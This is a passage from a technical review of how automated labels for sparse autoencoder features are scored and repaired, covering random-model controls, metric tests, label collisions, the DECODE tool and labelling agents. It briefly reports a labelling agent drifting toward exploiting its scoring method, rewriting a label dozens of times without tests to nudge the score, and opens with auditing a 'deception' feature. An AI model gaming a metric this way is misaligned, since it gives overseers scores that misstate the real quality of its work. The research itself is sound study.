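In an audit, the choice depends on what the auditor claims. An auditor who relies on a "deception" feature staying inactive needs to test it on many known cases of deception, including disguised ones. Showing that amplifying the feature makes the model deceptive would not help. An auditor who claims that a feature caused a decision needs to intervene on the feature during that decision, using values it takes on real text. Lamsiyah and colleagues would also want tests of alternative pathways before accepting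 that the unmodified model reached its decision through that feature.

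## Checking whether the scores themselves can be trusted

A label score can be trusted only if it is low when it should be. Researchers can check this by scoring labels for a model that has learned nothing, or by making a correct label wrong and seeing whether its score falls. They can also check whether a high-scoring label would fit many other features equally well.

### Labels for a model with random weights

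For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version had Pythia's weights from before training. Two others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model first turns tokens into. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random embedding each time a token occurred.

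They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 random features from each SAE and to score the labels, mainly by fuzzing. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that the scorer rates a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a scorer that guesses.

On Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection showed a similar pattern. The random versions scored relatively low on the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text did not change these results.

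### A false label or an uninformative one

The scorer is not always wrong to approve a label for a random model, because some of these labels appear to be true. In the version with Pythia's starting weights, one feature fires on the word "papers", and its label names that word and the academic and legal texts in which it occurs. Judging by the published examples, this label is true. Other labels are certainly poor, such as one that refers to nouns or adjectives "found in various contexts" when its feature fires on the letters "lat" in "latimes" and "superlativeness".

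A random model can have such a feature because it still gives every occurrence of "papers" the same embedding, which its random layers then transform in the same way apart from the influence of the surrounding text. Suppose the embeddings have the form x = Dz, where z is a long list with few non-zero entries and D holds one direction for each entry. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

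Changing the directions leaves z the same, so an SAE may still find the entry for "papers". In the control, the word has a different embedding each time, so there is nothing consistent to find. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, and in small experiments random networks seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main result.

High-scoring labels for a random model may therefore be true. But because a random model's features can also score highly, a high score is weaker evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. How much this matters depends on the use. An alarm that relies on a feature to detect the word "papers" would work equally well in a random model, but an auditor could not cite that feature as evidence of what the model learned in training. Heap and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs find more in trained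 models than in random ones, but they argue that a high average score is not enough to show it.

### Measures that separate trained from random models

Heap and colleagues expected random models to have simpler features, so they measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If p(t) is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples, the spread is the entropy

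H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A feature that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of 2.

In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer. It was generally lower in the random models, whose features did not become more complex in later layers. High entropy alone does not show that a model has learned anything, because the control's features had high entropy throughout and fired on a jumble of tokens. Unlike the others, the trained model had some features with both high entropy and a high label score. In the random versions, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to have worse labels. Heap and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary and do not treat entropy as a direct measure of how abstract a feature is.

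Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier comparisons that did find differences between trained and random models. Anthropic found that label scores distinguished well between trained and random models with a single layer, which fits the larger gap in the smallest Pythia model. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the data. In text, a word like "serendipitous" is rare, so sparse structure already corresponds to meaning before any model processes it.

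Another way to separate the two is to train several SAEs from different random starting points and check which features recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that labels for a GPT-2 with random weights can get high detection scores even though its features do not recur across SAEs. Recurrence is a useful second signal, but it can't replace testing the label, because a feature may recur without matching its label, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. A feature that doesn't recur isn't necessarily meaningless either, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from a trained model also learn different features.

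Lamsiyah and colleagues limit the finding about random models to "several tested settings", which seems right given the results for small models and chess. Researchers should therefore run a random version of the model they are studying and report its score alongside the real model's.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Randomising the SAE instead of the subject model tests whether the SAE has to learn anything for its labels to score well. An entirely untrained SAE did badly in Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed only part of each SAE at random values and trained the rest.

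They made three versions. With a *frozen decoder*, the directions that features add to the model's activations stay fixed at their random starting values. With a *frozen encoder*, the directions that determine which inputs make a feature fire stay fixed at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder. With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

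The label test used 200 features from each SAE. GPT-4o mini labelled each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A second copy of the model scored the labels by detection, using 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random passages that did not. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (0.87 in the paper's abstract). These figures come from a single training run. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

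The near tie is weaker evidence against label scores than it first appears. A detection test depends on when a feature fires, and the soft-frozen SAE could still learn this because its encoder was not frozen. Scores dropped a great deal when the encoder was random, so they did reflect whether the part of the SAE that the test measures had been trained.

"Near random" directions still have considerable room to learn. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a completely new direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the soft-frozen directions have almost no chance of coming close to an arbitrary true feature, but they define "close" as a cosine of 0.8 with that feature, so the calculation does not rule out partial alignment. When they tightened the limit on movement from the starting point to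 cosines of 0.9 and 0.95, scores for finding concepts and for editing the model stayed within 0.05 of those at 0.8. This suggests that the extra freedom was not the main reason for the SAE's success on those two tests.

The table gives their other results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while it still treats French as the language spoken there.

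| SAE | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing result suggests that interventions may not settle the question, but it does not contradict the low intervention scores that Paulo and colleagues found for random directions. An intervention score tests one feature with one label, while causal editing trains a mask to choose which features to change together, so a suitable combination of random directions may succeed.

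Korznikov and colleagues' statistics only partly support their description of partly random SAEs as matching fully trained ones. They made 30 comparisons per measure across two models. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on concept detection and in 20 on causal editing. With only three runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons could have missed real differences.

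Korznikov and colleagues support their argument with artificial data for which they knew the true features. They created 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combined about 20 at a time, using some much more often than others. Four SAE designs all reached an explained variance of 0.71, yet three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well from features that do not match the ones that generated them. A label could accurately describe when such a feature fires and still not describe any of the true features. The researchers present this as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not of SAEs themselves.

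### Changing the correct answer

A measure can also fail because its formula hardly reacts to mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures using the two checks that exposed the weakness of top-and-random sampling. The Missing Labels Test removes half of the correct marks for a concept, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds as many wrong marks as there are correct ones, to imitate a label that is too broad. A measure passes if its score falls for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

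The table gives results for real units, averaged over eight settings that include vision and language models. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both contain the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

| Measure | Units whose score fell, missing marks | Units whose score fell, extra marks | Result |
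|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |

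Most of the failures come from rare units. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 1,000 and its label picks out exactly those texts. If the label also picks out an equal number of wrong texts, its precision falls from 1 to 0.5, F1 falls to 0.67 and correlation to about 0.71. Accuracy falls only to 0.999, because the label is still right about nearly all the texts on which the feature does not fire. Balanced accuracy falls to 0.9995, a drop of 0.0005, which is below the minimum of 0.001 that Oikarinen and colleagues' test requires.

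The random-model results rely on measures that are lenient towards broad labels. Korznikov and colleagues scored labels by accuracy on equal numbers of activating and random silent texts, which estimates balanced accuracy, and Heap and colleagues used AUROC. Switching to F1 on natural text would probably lower the score of a label like the one for "lat", but it would not, and should not, lower the score of an accurate label for "papers".

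Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests based only on generated text are limited to measures that fail the Missing Labels Test, because generated examples never include everything that fits a concept. The problem with generation scoring is one case of this.

Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced the random extra marks with real broader categories. These may be more like the mistakes in real labels, which tend to cover related things. They describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable measure. Cosine similarity, for example, passes but is very sensitive to a unit's average activation, so they were wary of relying on it.

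Other measures of an SAE's quality may not settle whether a label score can be trusted. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared label scores with such measures for SAEs on image models. They split images into patches, had a model caption each patch, and adapted simulation to predict a feature's activation from the captions. These scores did not correlate with standard measures of SAE quality, nor did those measures correlate with one another. The researchers conclude that no single measure can establish whether SAE features are interpretable. Their own score may explain part of the disagreement, because they calculated it from five strongly activating images and five random ones, the kind of sampling that fails the Extra Labels Test.

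### One label for 101 features

A label can pass a sound test and still fail to identify its feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier study of circuits. They had used only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features at 18 different places in the two models. (The exact total is uncertain, because McCann lists 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features with one duplicate, which would leave 746.)

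McCann measures the ambiguity in bits. Picking out one of N features takes log₂ N bits, which is 9.50 for 722 features. If nₐ features share label a, the information that the labels provide is

I = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

where the sum is over all the distinct labels. It comes to 6.65 bits, or 70% of the maximum. The missing 2.85 bits mean that someone who knows a feature's label is, on average, about as uncertain as if choosing among seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of those bits, almost a third, while 129 of the 235 labels belong to just one feature each.

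A shared label can still be accurate. All 101 features may respond to plural nouns, and 60 of the 106 reused labels cover features in more than one layer, where a model might well represent the same property again. McCann accepts that some of this repetition could be informative about the model. But a statement such as "the model uses the plural-noun feature" is ambiguous, because any of the 101 features could be meant.

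The annotators sometimes knew more than they put in their labels. In separate notes, they described "plural nouns" features as active in algebra, in scientific texts or in several languages. Including those notes would often have made the labels unique. The choice of features probably matters too, since the most common labels mostly concern singular and plural, or gender. McCann attributes the greater overlap among the Gemma features largely to the collection covering more of them in the same conceptual area. The 82.1% is therefore not an estimate for features drawn at random from an SAE.

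The overlap was also measured on annotators' labels, not machine-written ones. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap at least as much, because explainers see fewer examples than these annotators did and the usual scores do not penalise a shared label, but did not test this. Machine labels are often longer than the three-word average in this collection, so they may repeat each other's exact wording less often even when they mean the same thing. Counting identical labels would then miss much of the overlap.

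Some features may share a label because they are near duplicates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found distinct features with almost identical decoder directions. It also reports that the features accounting for most of an SAE's activation tend to be more redundant and harder to interpret than the rest. In the median SAE it examined, the ten features that fired most often made up 7.8% of the total activation on an input. An average label score that counts every feature equally gives these ten almost no weight.

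### Discrimination scoring

Detection tests each feature separately, so it cannot reveal when two features share a label. If two features fire on the same test texts and have the same label, they get the same score. To fix this, McCann proposes *discrimination scoring*, which compares a feature with others that often fire on the same texts. It measures the overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of texts on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one fires.

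Suppose feature f fires on plural nouns in algebra, and a similar feature g fires on plural nouns in biology. The test draws one text on which only f fires and another on which only g fires. A scorer reads f's label and estimates how likely f is to fire on each. The score is

D(f) = average over g of P[J(t⁺) > J(t⁻)]

where J is the scorer's estimate, t⁺ is the text that activates only f, and t⁻ is the text that activates only g. The label "plural nouns" gives no reason to prefer either text, so its score should be around 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, McCann puts the cost at roughly 32 times that of a single detection score.

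Because each text activates only one of the two features, the method avoids a fault in EleutherAI's earlier test with neighbouring features, where a supposed counterexample might also activate the feature under test. But if f fires on plural nouns in algebra and g fires on all plural nouns, no text activates f without activating g, and the test has no pairs to compare. Feature splitting could make such cases common. An inaccurate label can also get a high score. The label "algebra" would distinguish f from the biology feature perfectly, even though f does not fire on most algebraic text without plural nouns. McCann therefore recommends using the score alongside existing ones, but has not yet run it on any features.

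A proposal that takes less compute is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that have the same label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. The division needs no new judgements from a language model, but it heavily penalises a true label for being shared, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural" instead.

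## Diagnosing and repairing bad labels

A low score means that the scorer's predictions about a feature were wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause. The remedy is to retrain the SAE if the feature has no pattern to describe, rewrite the label if the explainer missed the pattern, or change the test if the scorer misapplied a correct label.

### Three suspects for a low score

A small 2026 experiment ran into this problem. The experimenter took 40 random features from a 262,000-feature SAE for Gemma 3 27B and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write three labels for each. One label came from the feature's five strongest passages. The other two came from another model's text descriptions of Gemma's internal activations on such passages. A newer Claude model then scored the labels on the next ten strongest passages and on passages that activate other features.

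Detection and fuzzing scores were close to chance for all three kinds of label. In an embedding test, about 40% of the labels were closer in meaning to the non-activating texts than to the activating ones. Meaningless labels would do this about 50% of the time, and with only 40 features per method, 40% is hard to distinguish from 50%.

The experimenter suspected that the labels or the tests were at fault, and later criticised the choice of test passages, which all activated the features less strongly than the passages used to write the labels. But one example suggests that the problem may lie in the features. One feature's top three passages were about making money on Redbubble, a print-on-demand website. Its fourth resembled a honey shop's help page and its eighth was about an Indian bandit, so a short label is unlikely to cover them all.

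Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, inspected 200 randomly chosen features from an SAE of the same family and size as the one in the experiment, ten layers earlier in the same model. For 155 of them (77.5%), the top passages had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45 and inaccurate for 22. If the later layer is similar, most of the 40 features in the experiment had no clear pattern for an explainer to find.

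In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne reported a less discouraging result from a smaller SAE, with 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. They checked the first 50 labels from Delphi, the software library that Paulo and colleagues released with their pipeline, and judged 19 (38%) bad. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described a feature's inputs when it would have been better to describe its effect on the output. Two were false, including one about "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u". Three were unclear or too long, such as an 89-word list of weekdays and times that a person could replace with 14 words about event announcements.

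The two hand checks can't be compared directly, because they used different models, SAEs and standards. But together they suggest that the share of features with no pattern varies widely between SAEs, so researchers need to diagnose their own SAE before choosing a repair.

### Sorting failures with DECODE

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool for this diagnosis. For each feature, it shows 20 activating passages, five from each quarter of the activation range, and three labels, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label has a fuzzing score, a detection score and an embedding score.

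The tool also measures how far the explainers agree. It splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. If an explainer wrote p phrases, each has a weight of 1/p, so long labels don't count for more. The agreement score for three explainers is

S = (1/3) Σ [(Eₖ − 1)/2] Wₖ

where Eₖ is the number of explainers with a phrase in group k, and Wₖ is the total weight of the phrases in that group. If each explainer writes one phrase and all three match, S is 1. If two match and the third differs, S is 1/3. If none match, it is 0.

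In the first of three stages, a person compares pairs of features with similar directions to find concepts that an SAE has split arbitrarily. For example, one feature of Gemma 2 9B fired on "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another only on "state". Both labels could be accurate, so the person can spot the odd division only by comparing the two features. In the second stage, the person checks whether the labels match the passages, and in the third, they identify what went wrong if the labels don't match. A classifier learns from the person's decisions and sorts the remaining features.

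Three experts each used the tool for about two hours on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The table lists their results in the same order in both columns.

| Category | Meaning | Sorted by hand | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels match the pattern | 41, 40, 61 | 8,403; 7,567; 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | The feature has no coherent pattern | 16, 20, 25 | 7,123; 7,369; 7,613 |
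| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared word part or form | 3, 6, 4 | 70; 1,187; 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic or tone | 2, 3, 2 | 731; 243; 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 26, 16, 14 | 57; 18; 42 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures came from the SAE, not the explainers. The final totals are weak evidence for this, because the classifier sorted more than 99% of the features. As a check, one of the researchers re-sorted 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The score for agreement with this second sorting is F1 averaged over the five categories, so that rare categories count as much as common ones. The experts' decisions scored 0.60–0.65 (0.62 when all three experts' work was pooled), and the classifier's scored 0.23–0.29.

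The decisions made by hand support the conclusion, since each expert found at least twice as many noisy features as features whose labels had missed something. However, the tool did not choose these features at random. "Noisy" may also cover features with nothing wrong with them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features, and those best described by their outputs, may need a category of their own. Pythia's pronoun feature, which fires on assorted function words, could easily be classed as noisy.

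Using only fixed score thresholds, Kim and colleagues identified just 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well-explained. The experts identified 67–87% of the noisy features, but recognised fewer of the well-explained ones than the thresholds did.

### When explainers agree on a wrong label

Kim and colleagues borrow the idea of agreement from research in which several people independently classify the same interviews or documents. Agreement is good evidence if the people make independent mistakes. Suppose each of three explainers is wrong about 30% of features. All three will be wrong about only 2.7% of features if their mistakes are independent, but they could all be wrong about the same 30% if the mistakes come from misleading passages that all three have seen.

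After seeing the passages that activate the "don't stop" feature, all three explainers could easily mislabel it "the word 'stop'", and S would be 1. Kim and colleagues also use the scores because they recognise that explainers may share biases. But their tests use no hard negatives, so the tests are unlikely to include a "stop" that does not activate the feature. Llama also scores its own labels, which Oikarinen and Weng advise against.

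A phrase shared by the labels can also influence the person judging them. One expert read the shared phrase "missing" before looking at a feature's passages, found few matches and marked the labels as bad. The expert later noticed that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the decision. The expert reversed decisions on three features in this way. The two experts who read the passages first reversed none, so Kim and colleagues recommend that order.

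### Agents that test their own labels

An explainer that can run experiments does not have to rely on the passages it is given. Meng and colleagues describe SAGE, a framework by Han and colleagues, as an agent that repeatedly proposes a label, tests it against activations and refines it. Ma and colleagues' counterexamples serve a similar purpose. Kim and colleagues object that a language model still makes the final judgement in such systems, and its errors may go unnoticed.

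Parkhamchuk and Payne gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools like those on Neuronpedia. The agent looks at passages from across the activation range and at the tokens the feature promotes, then forms a hypothesis about what the feature represents. To test it, the agent writes texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, pairs that differ in one element, and unusual cases meant to prove the hypothesis wrong. For one feature that seemed to be about video, it wrote sentences about music videos. The feature did not fire on them, and the agent concluded that the feature concerned recorded evidence. The agent can also amplify a feature while the model writes, score the label and start another round.

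Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the agent with Delphi and with interpretability researchers who used Neuronpedia. The table gives average scores for 27 features.

| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The agent did not improve the score, although it corrected some individual errors. For example, Delphi had labelled one feature as responding to the word "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns about television. At $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, labelling 16,384 features with the agent would cost between about $6,400 and $28,000. Labelling the same number with Paulo and colleagues' explainer would cost about $3, at the price they estimated.

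The agent lost track of early findings in long investigations and sometimes replaced a correct label with a worse one. For one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then rewrote the label 45 times without further tests, which improved its score by 2%. It rarely used steering because a correct claim about outputs doesn't raise a detection or fuzzing score. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that every approach they tried drifted towards exploiting the scoring method.

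Parkhamchuk and Payne read the experts' low scores as weak evidence that the SAE's features limit how well any label can score. Such a limit could explain why the agent did not beat Delphi, but not why the experts scored more than 20 points lower on detection. The scorer seems a likelier cause. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while an expert's label that covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. A scorer that applied the expert's label correctly should have recognised every "so far" as well. Parkhamchuk and Payne believe that the extra qualifications in experts' labels confuse the scorer, which was also Haiku.

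They consider the experts' labels better than the automatic ones, but they chose the criteria themselves, and the experts were trying to meet those criteria. To find out which labels are better, somebody would have to test both sets on new texts with a different scorer, or with people. Until then, an agent that optimises its label for a detection score may learn to leave out true details.

### Several labels for one feature

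The natural repair for a polysemantic feature is a separate label for each thing it responds to. If 60% of a feature's activations are on clothing and 40% are on the name "Ernest", the label "clothing" has a recall of at most 0.6. Adding a second label, "Ernest", can raise recall to 1 without lowering the precision of the first.

A longer list always fits the passages shown to the explainer at least as well as a shorter one. Given 40 passages, an explainer could write a separate description for each, and the list would predict nothing about new text. Each item must therefore improve predictions on passages the explainer has not seen, including hard negatives.

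Boggust and colleagues use a structured notation that can join alternatives with "or". They found that this worked for simple cases such as clothing and "Ernest", but gave incoherent lists for more tangled features. One list joined "by", "last", "then", an opening bracket and an arrow. They suggest combining their notation with work by Kopf and colleagues on separating a polysemantic feature's activations before labelling them. A list is a poor repair for the features that Kim and colleagues call noisy, because their activations may not fall into groups.

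### Explainers that read a feature's direction

Meng and colleagues do without activating passages once their explainer is trained. They give a model a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:" and add the feature's direction to its internal state at the last few tokens:

h′ = h + α n v/|v|

Here h is the state at a token, v is the feature's decoder direction, and |v| is its length. The factor n is the average length of the states at those tokens, which keeps the change in proportion, and α, usually 0.2, sets its strength. The researchers trained the layers after this point to produce the feature's Neuronpedia label. Many of these labels are poor, so the researchers first had a language model discard pairs in which the passages were inconsistent or the label was vague or did not fit.

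The trained models were tested on features left out of training. The table gives the percentage of new labels that a language model judged to agree with the Neuronpedia label. The strict tests include only features that got top marks for consistency and specificity. This kind of SAE prioritizes low-numbered features during training.

| Model and number of training labels | Ordinary test | Strict test | Strict test, low-numbered features |
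|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 12,000 | 19.6% | 14.6% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12,000 | 32.9% | 35.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

The jump from about 2% to more than 50% means the direction alone carries a lot of information about what a feature is for. The skill also transferred to another SAE on the same layer, where the best model's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 56–66% of the time without more training. Labelling a new SAE this way doesn't require running a large corpus through the subject model. But later layers were harder. With 12,000 training labels, agreement at layer 53 of the 27B model was only 20–46%.

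Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between labels doesn't show that they are accurate. The language model that judged agreement accepted two labels if one was a broader version of the other, so "the word 'stop'" would agree with "'stop' after 'don't'". The explainer may also have learned the faults of the labels it was trained on, though its own labels are sometimes better. For a feature that fires on "forever" in varied contexts, Neuronpedia's label was about lasting, enduring and eternal states, while the explainer's was "forever".

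The test features had also passed the quality filter, which most features in the hand check would have failed. The prompt requires a concept for every direction, so when a feature has no coherent pattern, the trained model may still give it a label that reads as well as the others. Since the filter gives lower scores to labels that list unrelated meanings, the explainer had little chance to learn to describe polysemantic features.

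The explainer also receives only the decoder direction, not the encoder direction that determines when the feature fires. Its labels might therefore describe the feature's effect on outputs better than the inputs that activate it, although the labels used for training came from activating passages. Testing the labels separately on inputs and outputs would show which they describe better.

### Vague wording and a structured alternative

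Even an explainer that finds the right pattern may describe it ambiguously. Huang and colleagues cite the GPT-4 label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It could mean that the neuron fires only on periods, or that it fires on all sentence-ending punctuation but mainly on periods. Suppose the neuron fires only on periods, and a test contains ten periods, five question marks and five exclamation marks. The label's precision is 1 on the first reading and 0.5 on the second.

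The phrase "related to", which appears in more than 30% of the GPT-4 labels, causes similar trouble. Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. People resolve such questions by asking each other what they meant, but someone reading a stored label can't do that. Huang and colleagues argue that a restricted form of English might help, but readers would need training to interpret it. In that case, something with exact rules, such as a programming language, might be better.

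Boggust and colleagues took up the suggestion with *semantic regexes*, which are modelled on programmers' search patterns. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches all the forms of a word, and a *field* matches anything in a category of meaning. An explainer can put these in sequence, offer alternatives, make parts optional or limit them to a context. The label for a feature that fires on times of day followed by "p.m." is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. A label for the "don't stop" feature could put the symbols "don't" and "stop" in sequence to show that both words are needed.

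One study compared semantic regexes with two ways of writing labels in ordinary English, on 100 features per layer from three SAEs. The regexes were about as accurate overall, and more accurate than the 2023 prompt format on several measures. The typical regex was 41 characters long, compared with 55 and 139 for the English labels. When the explainer labelled the same feature again from different passages, it gave an identical regex 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the English methods. Some of this consistency comes from having fewer ways to write a label, but it still makes duplicate features easier to find.

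In a study with 24 AI experts, participants read a label and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. For nine of the 12 features, participants separated the two kinds of phrase at least as well with regexes as with English labels. One participant who read an English label about hours in the "p.m." format left out "p.m.", while everyone who saw the regex included it. Participants needed only a short description and one example, which suggests that the training Huang and colleagues worried about can be brief. But all 12 features already had accurate labels of both kinds, so the study didn't measure how often the explainer writes a good label.

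The notation also keeps some of the vagueness it was meant to remove, because someone still has to decide what belongs to a field, even though a program can check a symbol. Boggust and colleagues give the example of `[:field musician:]` for a feature that fires on the names of famous musicians, but a reader might reasonably expect a feature with that label to fire on "guitarist" too. The rules also don't specify whether a symbol for "fruit" matches "Fruit". Since accuracy hardly changed, the main benefit is that a wrong label is easier to recognise and refute.

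### Whether stronger explainers solve the problem

Paulo and colleagues found that larger explainers produced higher-scoring labels, but that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did little better than Llama 3.1 70B. They had not adapted their prompts to Claude, and they caution that doing so might have improved its labels. Smaller scorers also gave lower scores, so a fair comparison of explainers has to use the same scorer for all of them.

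Newer models have not clearly changed this. Haiku with a full set of tools did no better than Delphi, and in the experiment on 40 features, labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to chance. These results show that using a recent model is not enough, but neither experiment varied only the explainer, so they can't show how much a stronger model would help.

Meng and colleagues' trained explainers improved with size, from about 20% agreement for the 1B model to 48% for the 27B model on the ordinary test. But each model was explaining features from its own SAE, so some of the difference may come from the features. When the 27B model labelled the 1B model's features, through a learned mapping between the two models' activations, agreement was 17–39%. The 1B model's own labels, after training on 24,000 examples, got 15–36%. The larger model therefore did only slightly better than the smaller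 one on the smaller model's features, though imperfections in the mapping may partly explain this.

A more capable explainer might correct five of the 19 bad labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined, using the same passages. Some of the five missed a pattern that it might notice, such as tokens ending in "u". The others were too long, such as an 89-word label about event announcements, and it could certainly write a shorter one. Another seven labels overlooked a feature's effect on the output, and correcting them would require evidence about outputs, which Delphi does not give its explainer. The remaining seven were too broad or too narrow, which Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute to a lack of weaker activations, counterexamples and adversarial texts.
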